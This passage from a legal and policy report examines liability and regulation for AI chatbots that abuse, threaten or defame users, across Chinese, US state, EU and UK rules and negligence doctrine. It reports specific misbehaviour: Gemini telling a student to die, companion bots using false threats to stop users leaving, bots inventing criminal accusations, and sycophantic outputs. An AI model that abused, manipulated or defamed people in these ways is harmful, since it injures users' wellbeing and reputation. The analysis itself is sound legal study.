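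Neither set of measures gives the user a claim for damages. A breach might help show fault in a lawsuit under the Civil Code, but compensation for mental suffering would still require serious harm. The 2026 measures may not even cover users of Gemini or ChatGPT, since Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

### California: a claim for at least $1,000

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

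That definition, which depends on what the system can do, could include ChatGPT or Gemini. The Chinese test depends on the kind of interaction the service provides. The California statute exempts bots that companies or users employ only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but many people also use general assistants for company. It also exempts chatbots that discuss only a video game, and simple voice-controlled speakers that do not form relationships. A tool that only helps with code is outside the statute, so an American counterpart to Jianghan might be too.

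The company that makes a covered chatbot available has three main duties. It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must give reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly encouraging sexual conduct.

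None of this prohibits a chatbot from calling an adult worthless or accusing them of theft. Even repeated sexual advances in text, which many Replika reviewers have complained about, do not violate the statute when the user is an adult.

Gemini's "Please die" message is closer to what the statute covers. A user who received it today could argue that it was suicide content and that Google's protocol had failed to prevent it. But the statute requires a protocol and does not require that it catch every message. Google could show the court its filters and test results and say that one message got past them. The user would have a stronger case if Google had no protocol or did not follow the one it had.

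Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In other American statutes and cases, injury in fact means a real and personal harm, which is a fairly low threshold. If courts read it that way here, several nights of bad sleep might be enough. That would give plaintiffs a much better claim than the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which probably requires more severe symptoms.

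The user would still have to show that the violation caused the injury. A company that fails to publish its protocol breaks the statute, but that failure does not cause a user's distress.

It is also unclear how courts will count violations. Suppose a companion app has no protocol, and on ten evenings its chatbot sends the same user a message urging them to die. A court might count the missing protocol as one violation, worth $1,000, or each message as a separate violation, for a total of $10,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because damages could add up. A $100 liability cap in the terms of service would probably not reduce the award, since California law forbids contracts that excuse a company from responsibility for breaking the law.

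### New York and the newer state laws

New York's statute, which took effect on 5 November 2025, is narrower. *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), section 1701 of the state's General Business Law, makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm that *the user* expresses. It does not require the company to control what the chatbot says before the user expresses such thoughts. Reddy had said nothing about suicide, so a New York companion that sent him Gemini's message would not obviously break this section.

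The state also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the notice must appear when an interaction begins and at least every three hours after that, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a user cannot sue under the statute.

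Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, also focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. Just Security reports that the new laws also restrict certain manipulative tactics toward minors, including messages in which the chatbot acts as if it has been abandoned. Adults who receive the same messages don't get this protection. These restrictions are the closest American legislation has come to regulating how a companion chatbot treats a user who wants to leave.

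California's legislature has been working on a broader law for children. In 2025 it passed AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain harmful things, such as encouraging self-harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two parallel replacements, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which were before the legislature in July 2026. The state senate had already passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to none.

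As amended in June, SB 1119 would require companies to assess and reduce the risk of several kinds of harm to children, including severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm. The bill also lists specific chatbot behaviours for companies to prevent, such as encouraging self-harm, flattering excessively and discouraging a child from taking breaks. Insults are not on the list, but a company could hardly assess psychological risk to children while ignoring abuse. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could sue for actual and punitive damages. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A 13-year-old like the plaintiff in *Emma v. Google* would gain far more from this bill than an adult like Reddy.

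### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

No federal statute deals specifically with how chatbots treat adult users. The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill that Congress does not appear to have passed, would help an abused user most, because the harms it lists include emotional distress. If it became law in that form, a user could avoid the usual objection that product law compensates only physical injury.

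Congress and the White House have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft legislation overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and no federal law overriding the chatbot statutes appears to have passed.

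The order said that the draft legislation should spare state laws on child safety. That leaves SB 243's protections for adults, which a user like Reddy would need, more exposed than its protections for children. It also gives state legislators another reason to focus chatbot laws on minors.

### What regulators have done

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit harm from their chatbots when used as companions, especially harm to children. It used its power to gather information for studies, which does not require it to suspect lawbreaking. Just Security reported that almost a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

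The FTC would find it difficult to bring a case against a company because its chatbot insults users, even if it wanted to. It can act against unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury, but under its policy since 1980, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It would have an easier case against a company that advertised its companion chatbot as kind and safe after receiving complaints of abuse, because that would be deception. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

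State attorneys general have been more active. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots endangered children, and Florida is among the states that have sued OpenAI. These suits, like the eight state suits of October 2026, rely largely on consumer-protection law. A state suing under these laws need not prove that any particular user suffered severe distress. It can also obtain an order changing how a chatbot works, which an individual with a small claim would struggle to afford to pursue. But any penalties usually go to the state rather than to the users harmed.

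Officials have mostly complained about chatbots that are too agreeable. In a letter to AI developers quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 attorneys general called "sycophantic and delusional outputs" dark patterns, meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose for themselves. Their concerns included chatbots that fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions.

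Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, a case that Duan and colleagues cite as a sign of stricter European enforcement against emotional AI. The fine concerned the company's legal basis for using people's data and its lack of age checks, not anything Replika said.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) similarly bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

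An insult does not normally meet these conditions, because it does not lead the user to decide anything. The companion that threatens a departing user fits them much better, because its false threats keep the user from leaving and make the user ill. The ban covers manipulation that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective, and one of the Act's recitals explains that the company need not have intended the harm. This weakens any argument by the company that nobody *purposefully* built the technique.

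The maximum fine for a banned practice under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with roughly $30,000 under the Chinese measures. Users can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to claim damages. A breach might still help them prove a defect under the new product liability directive.

A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

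### Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces it, said in November 2024 that it covers chatbots on sites where users can share what a chatbot writes or make characters for others to use. It also covers AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that only answers one user in private, without searching the web, was outside the Act unless it could generate pornography. The government announced in February 2026 that it intended to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

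Since 17 March 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal material, such as criminal threats and encouragement of suicide. Since 25 July 2025, covered services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some lawful but harmful content, including bullying. Adults have no comparable protection from lawful insults. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the Act gives users no claim for compensation.

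The table compares the rules as they apply to adults. "Sue" means a claim for compensation under the rules themselves.

| Rules | Threats and urging suicide | Insults | False statements about the user | Can the user sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, human-like services (2026) | Yes | If they amount to verbal violence | Arguably | No |
| China, generative AI (2023) | If they endanger well-being | If they endanger well-being | If they harm reputation or honour | No |
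| California, SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm content only | No | No | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, AI companions | Only suicidal thoughts or self-harm the user expresses | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | If they distort a decision and risk significant harm | Hardly ever | If they distort a decision and risk significant harm | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | If criminal, on covered services | Only if criminal | Rarely | No |

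## What would reasonable care require of a vendor?

Negligence law requires a vendor to take the precautions a reasonable company would take, not to prevent every abusive reply. For a large chatbot, those precautions probably include an automatic check on replies, a complaints channel that somebody reads, and quick action on specific reports. The vendor of a companion app probably has to do more. This is partly guesswork, because no court appears to have set a standard of care for hostile messages. The closest ruling is a Chinese one about a university campus.

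### How a court decides what care was due

American courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of taking precautions.

**Foreseeability** concerns the general kind of harm, so Vidhay Reddy would not have to show that Google could have predicted the words "stain on the universe". Abuse of that kind has been foreseeable since at least February 2023, when Microsoft described how Bing went wrong. Severity depends partly on scale. Someone who insults one stranger can assume the stranger will probably cope, but a company with tens of millions of users knows that some of them are suicidal, even if it doesn't know which.

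**Custom**, meaning what other companies in the industry do, is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. The same reasoning limits how much it helps a vendor to call its safeguards industry-leading, as OpenAI's expert did in *Walters*.

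Hand also devised the best-known test for whether a precaution is required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. A filter costing $500,000 a year would halve its abusive outputs, 1% of which cause a harm worth $20,000. All these figures are invented. The result depends on how often the chatbot abuses people:

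| | One abusive output per 10 million conversations | One per million |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive outputs a year | 3,650 | 36,500 |
| Outputs the filter prevents | 1,825 | 18,250 |
| $20,000 harms it prevents | 18.25 | 182.5 |
| Value of the harm prevented | $365,000 | $3.65 million |
| Cost of the filter | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Is the filter due? | No | Yes |

The break-even point is about one abusive output per 7.3 million conversations. No chatbot has a published rate, so outsiders cannot tell which column describes Gemini or Yuanbao. A court would probably have little sympathy for a vendor that never tried to estimate its own rate.

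The calculation leaves out the filter's drawbacks for users. Suppose it also wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, and we value the user's annoyance at 10 cents each time. The filter would then block 36.5 million harmless conversations a year, and the annoyance would total $3.65 million, cancelling the whole benefit in the second column.

The calculation also leaves out momentary upset. In the first column, the filter costs $135,000 more than the harm it prevents. It also prevents about 1,807 abusive outputs that would have caused no serious harm, so valuing the upset avoided at $75 per output would close the gap. Few people would pay $75 to avoid being told to get lost, though more might pay it to avoid being told "Please die". But American negligence law rarely compensates such upset, so a court might well refuse to count it.

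Average harm across all users can also mislead, because serious harm is probably concentrated among those who are lonely or unwell. A filter may be worth running on companion chats even if it is not worth running on every conversation. A court should therefore compare the cost and benefit of each additional precaution, including partial ones.

Juries sometimes object when a company weighs the cost of a fix against the harm it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), the California case about the Pinto's fuel tank, the jury heard evidence that Ford had done this and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. If a vendor writes down a table like the one above, a plaintiff's lawyer will probably show it to the jury.

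The formula also covers only whether the company was careless. A user whose only harm is emotional must still persuade the court that the company owed a duty to prevent it.

### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about a university. He was asking for a sibling's application, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). The chatbot gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he showed it the official admissions information. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, so he did, asking for ¥9,999.

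The court dismissed the case, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, citing a court announcement on 29 December, though English-language reports often date it to January 2026.

The promise did not bind the company, for four reasons set out in the *Zhejiang Legal Daily* (2026). An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to make or deliver a promise of its own. Ordinary social and business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. And nothing the company had done suggested it was willing to be bound by the chatbot's words.

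Liang's case is compatible with *Moffatt*, which Air Canada lost on facts that look similar. Airlines use chatbots to explain fares, and a customer can reasonably believe the explanation. A reasonable user would not expect a general-purpose chatbot to have authority to bet ¥100,000 of its maker's money. Moffatt also lost money, whereas Liang offered no valid evidence of any loss.

The court did not apply strict liability to Liang's claim over the false information. It held that generative AI is a service, so a claimant must prove fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which to inspect its quality, and that the information it produces is not usually highly dangerous. It also thought that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control the output, and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

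The third reason is the most doubtful. A company has little control over any particular reply, but the retraining of Gemma suggests that it has a good deal of control over how often its model goes wrong. Manufacturers likewise cannot foresee which bottle will crack, and the law still holds them liable when one does.

The court then described the care that a provider owes, dividing it into three duties:

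- For toxic, harmful or illegal content that the law prohibits, the provider has a strict duty of review.
- It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate and specific warning where important interests are at stake.
- It must take the technical measures usual in the industry to make answers reliable. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up documents before it answers.

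The court found that the company had done enough by putting warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and by using retrieval. CTILS adds that the standard is higher for services that extend into health care, counselling or emotional companionship. The court also said that these duties would change as the technology does, so the measures that protected this company in 2025 may not be enough for another in 2027.

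### How an insult would fare in Hangzhou

An insulted user would have one advantage over Liang. Liang complained of a purely economic loss, so the court could not infer wrongdoing from the loss itself and had to look for a breach of duty. The court contrasted his case with violations of absolute rights, such as personality rights. Chinese law protects dignity as a personality right, so abuse comes closer to being wrongful in itself.

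The user would mainly have to show that the abuse falls under the first duty. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the *Zhejiang Legal Daily*, reads that duty as an obligation of result, meaning that the provider is at fault if the service generates content that the law prohibits, however hard it tried to prevent this. For accuracy, he thinks the provider only has to take reasonable measures.

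If Cheng is right, and "Please die" counts as prohibited content, a Chinese user in Reddy's position would not need to name a precaution that the company omitted, which would put him in a much better position than in America. But this rule would amount to strict liability for abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the court's view that providers cannot sufficiently control what their models write. A later court could read strict review as requiring good filters rather than perfect ones. Yuanbao's "get lost" might not count as prohibited content.

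A false accusation is harder to classify because it is inaccurate information, for which reasonable measures are enough, but may also be unlawful defamation, for which they may not be. If a court treated every false accusation of a crime as prohibited content, the lenient rule on accuracy would cover little except harmless mistakes such as the one about Liang's campus.

Even a user who proved fault might get very little money. Xu Wei (2025), a Chinese legal scholar, argues that damages for violations of personality rights by generative AI should be low and should usually exclude compensation for distress, because the provider was only careless and the output normally reaches few people. CTILS leaves open what extra precautions a provider would owe if a hallucination caused mental harm or death, especially to a vulnerable user.

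### Can a vendor's own rules count against it?

Some of the rules that vendors publish for their models forbid abuse. The section "Don't engage in abuse" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) bars "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it. In one example, a short, balding professor asks the model to make fun of him. OpenAI marks jokes about his height and hair as the correct response and a refusal as a violation.

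The rule ranks low in the Spec's order of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user's request to be roasted should generally override it. Users cannot override the higher-ranked bans on hateful content and on helping with bombs.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, issued on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. The update dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. An unprovoked message telling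 a student to die would plainly conflict with care and with the value of minimising harm.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its chatbot, Claude, restricts deployers more directly. It lists protections that a deployer's instructions cannot remove, including one that Claude should refuse to demean users in ways they would not want. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) already included principles for choosing the response that most clearly treats people "with respect and dignity" and the one least likely to strike users as sexual harassment.

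American courts often let a jury see that a company broke its own rules, but those rules do not set the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle cited the store's manual on spills. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that treated the manual as a measure of ordinary care, because a company may hold its staff to a higher standard than the law requires. If every such rule became a legal duty, companies would write vaguer rules.

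Vendors have also been careful not to promise that their models will follow their published guidelines. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals and promises to be open about this, for instance in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These statements help a company deny that it guaranteed polite replies, but they also show it foresaw that its chatbot might be rude.

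A rule against abuse is fairly weak evidence of negligence because it describes a result without identifying what the engineers should have done. Test results would be better evidence. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. If a company's tests showed a model demeaning users and the company released it without a fix, a plaintiff could point to a known danger and a specific decision to ignore it.

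### Testing and monitoring

Testing before release is the most obvious precaution, but it can easily miss very rare abuse. If a vendor runs *n* test conversations and sees no abuse, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model abuses users in fewer than one in a million conversations would therefore take about three million clean tests, and showing a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million. In the earlier example, whether reasonable care required the filter depended on which of those two rates was the true one.

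It is more practical to test the conditions most likely to cause trouble. Soligo and colleagues got frustrated responses from Gemma after only eight turns of repeated rejection. Long conversations deserve particular attention because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in them. A company that has admitted this would struggle to defend its testing as reasonable if it tested only single questions.

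A vendor can also limit the length of conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted Bing to five turns per session, days after reporting that long sessions confused the model. The limit took very little work to build, but it made the chatbot much less useful, and Microsoft began raising it within a week. A permanent limit that tight would hurt users today more than it helped them, because they rely on long conversations for work.

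System cards often include a harassment score, which mostly reflects whether a model avoids producing prohibited content when asked for it, such as a threatening message to an ex-partner. A model could refuse every such request and still abuse its own user, so a company that offered the score as proof of care would not be addressing Reddy's complaint.

Monitoring after release can catch problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew an o4-mini update less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of replies. The notes do not specify what was flagged, but they show that a large vendor can notice a change for the worse and reverse it within days. Other large vendors would need a good reason for being unable to do the same.

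### Filters on what the chatbot writes

An output classifier is a program that checks each reply. The best public figures come from Anthropic's work on stopping people from extracting instructions for weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that filters cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. A successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed far less computing.

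None of these figures measures abuse of the user. Abuse should be easier to catch in one respect, because a student doing homework is not trying to trick the filter. But it is harder in another, because it depends more on context. While a dangerous recipe is dangerous in almost any conversation, "please die" may be a line in a murder mystery, so the filter has to distinguish words addressed to the user from dialogue written for a character.

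If an abuse filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of conversations, the invented service would lose 18.25 million conversations a year. At 10 cents each, that is about $1.8 million. Adding the $500,000 running cost gives about $2.3 million, less than the $3.65 million of harm prevented in the second column, so reasonable care would again require the filter. The case for a filter therefore depends on its error rate about as much as on its price, and a plaintiff's expert would need evidence of both.

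A filter's timing also matters, because chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the end may act after the user has read everything. One that checks continuously could have stopped Gemini's ten-sentence message after the first or second sentence, before Reddy reached "Please die".

Small deployers can't easily argue that they couldn't afford to screen their chatbots' replies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company gives developers moderation tools, and its main moderation service is free and has categories for harassment and threats. A companion app's deployer that didn't run such a check on the app's replies would probably be negligent under the Hand formula, even if abuse were very rare.

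### Hostile personas and the word "stop"

A company that tells its model to play a cruel character should be able to foresee cruelty without an experiment. The persona experiments by Lu and colleagues add little here, because they measured whether models complied with harmful questions, not whether they attacked the person asking.

It seems reasonable to require that users choose a hostile character knowingly, that the cruelty stay within the fiction, and that it end when the user says "stop". Banning such characters would take away something that many adults enjoy. A deployer could have its program recognise a short list of stop words and remove the persona's instructions before the next reply. This would cost very little, and it would have helped the user in the earlier example whose chatbot kept joking about a dead mother. It would also be easy to prove that a deployer had left this feature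 out.

Stricter limits are justified when the user is a child. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that require its model to refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play with them, according to the *Model Release Notes*. Such a rule works only if the company knows or estimates the user's age.

### Complaints and logs

A reporting tool costs little and may be the most valuable precaution against a repeated harm, because a report makes the vendor aware of a specific problem. But the tool is only useful if somebody acts on the reports. Some Replika users downvoted sexual advances and continued to receive them. Robby Starbuck's notices, which went to Google's legal department, show why a complaint should reach someone with the power to change the system.

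A vendor also needs records to investigate complaints. Without logs, Tencent could not have cleared its user of provoking Yuanbao. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises AI providers to keep incident logs, each version of their on-screen warnings, and records of how they handle complaints. For an abusive reply, a useful record would include the full conversation, the model version, the deployer's standing instructions and the filter results. Engineers could then rerun the conversation to see how often the abuse recurs and whether a proposed fix works.

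### Blocking a name or correcting the fact

If someone reports a false accusation, the quickest response is to stop the chatbot from discussing that person. OpenAI has done this. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had reported the bribery. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

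A name filter is cheap and reliable, but it blocks responses about everyone who shares the name, such as every David Mayer. A politician could also use one to suppress unfavorable facts.

Correcting the model itself is more precise in theory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a small part of a model to change individual facts, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts. Editing also requires that the model has stored the claim to be corrected, and the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen committed murder may never have been stored.

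Writing about copyright, Xiong Qi (2025) argues that a provider's necessary measures may include changing the model's parameters when a particular prompt consistently reproduces infringing content. This is a sensible distinction, and applied to defamation it would require more of a company whose chatbot invents the same criminal conviction every time someone enters a name than of one whose chatbot did so once. It is also practical, because both sides can run the prompt.

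Two other measures require neither blocking nor editing. The chatbot can search the web before it makes claims about a real person, as ChatGPT was doing by the time Holmen complained. The developer can also train it to say when it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older model almost never declined to answer and got 75% wrong. The newer one declined 52% of the time and got 26% wrong, while its share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 22%. The questions were not about private individuals, but the result suggests that a model can give far fewer false answers while giving almost as many correct ones. A plaintiff like Mark Walters could now cite this training as a precaution and use these figures as evidence that it works.

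Neither measure helps people who have already read the falsehood. Xu suggests sending a correction to users who saw it or posting one on a dedicated page. A company could contact those users only if its logs showed who had received the statement. It would also have to word the correction carefully, since a notice that a named man did not murder his children may remind people of a story they had forgotten.

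### What users would give up

Most of these precautions require a person or a program to examine private conversations. OpenAI says that it monitors use with privacy safeguards, but users may not find that very reassuring, and those who most need protection from abuse often have the most sensitive chats. Long retention adds to the risk, because conversations kept to protect users from the chatbot can end up with lawyers in lawsuits that don't involve those users. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* might need them as evidence in its copyright case.

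A vendor can monitor conversations with less intrusion by having software scan replies, keeping detailed records only of conversations that the software flags or a user reports, and letting staff read a conversation only when the user complains or someone appears to be in danger. This would miss abuse that the software doesn't flag and the user doesn't report. That seems acceptable for a general assistant, because there is little evidence that isolated insults cause serious harm. It is harder to accept for a companion app, where a frightened or dependent user may never complain.

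Strict filters would also block some of the fiction and banter users want. Courts applying the Hand formula should count this loss as part of the burden, even though it is hard to value in money and the users affected will not be in court. The loss is small for a filter aimed at unprovoked abuse, because it can leave requested jokes and fiction alone. It is larger for a filter that blocks every harsh sentence. The professor who asked for jokes about his hair, for example, could fairly complain if a chatbot gave him sympathy instead.
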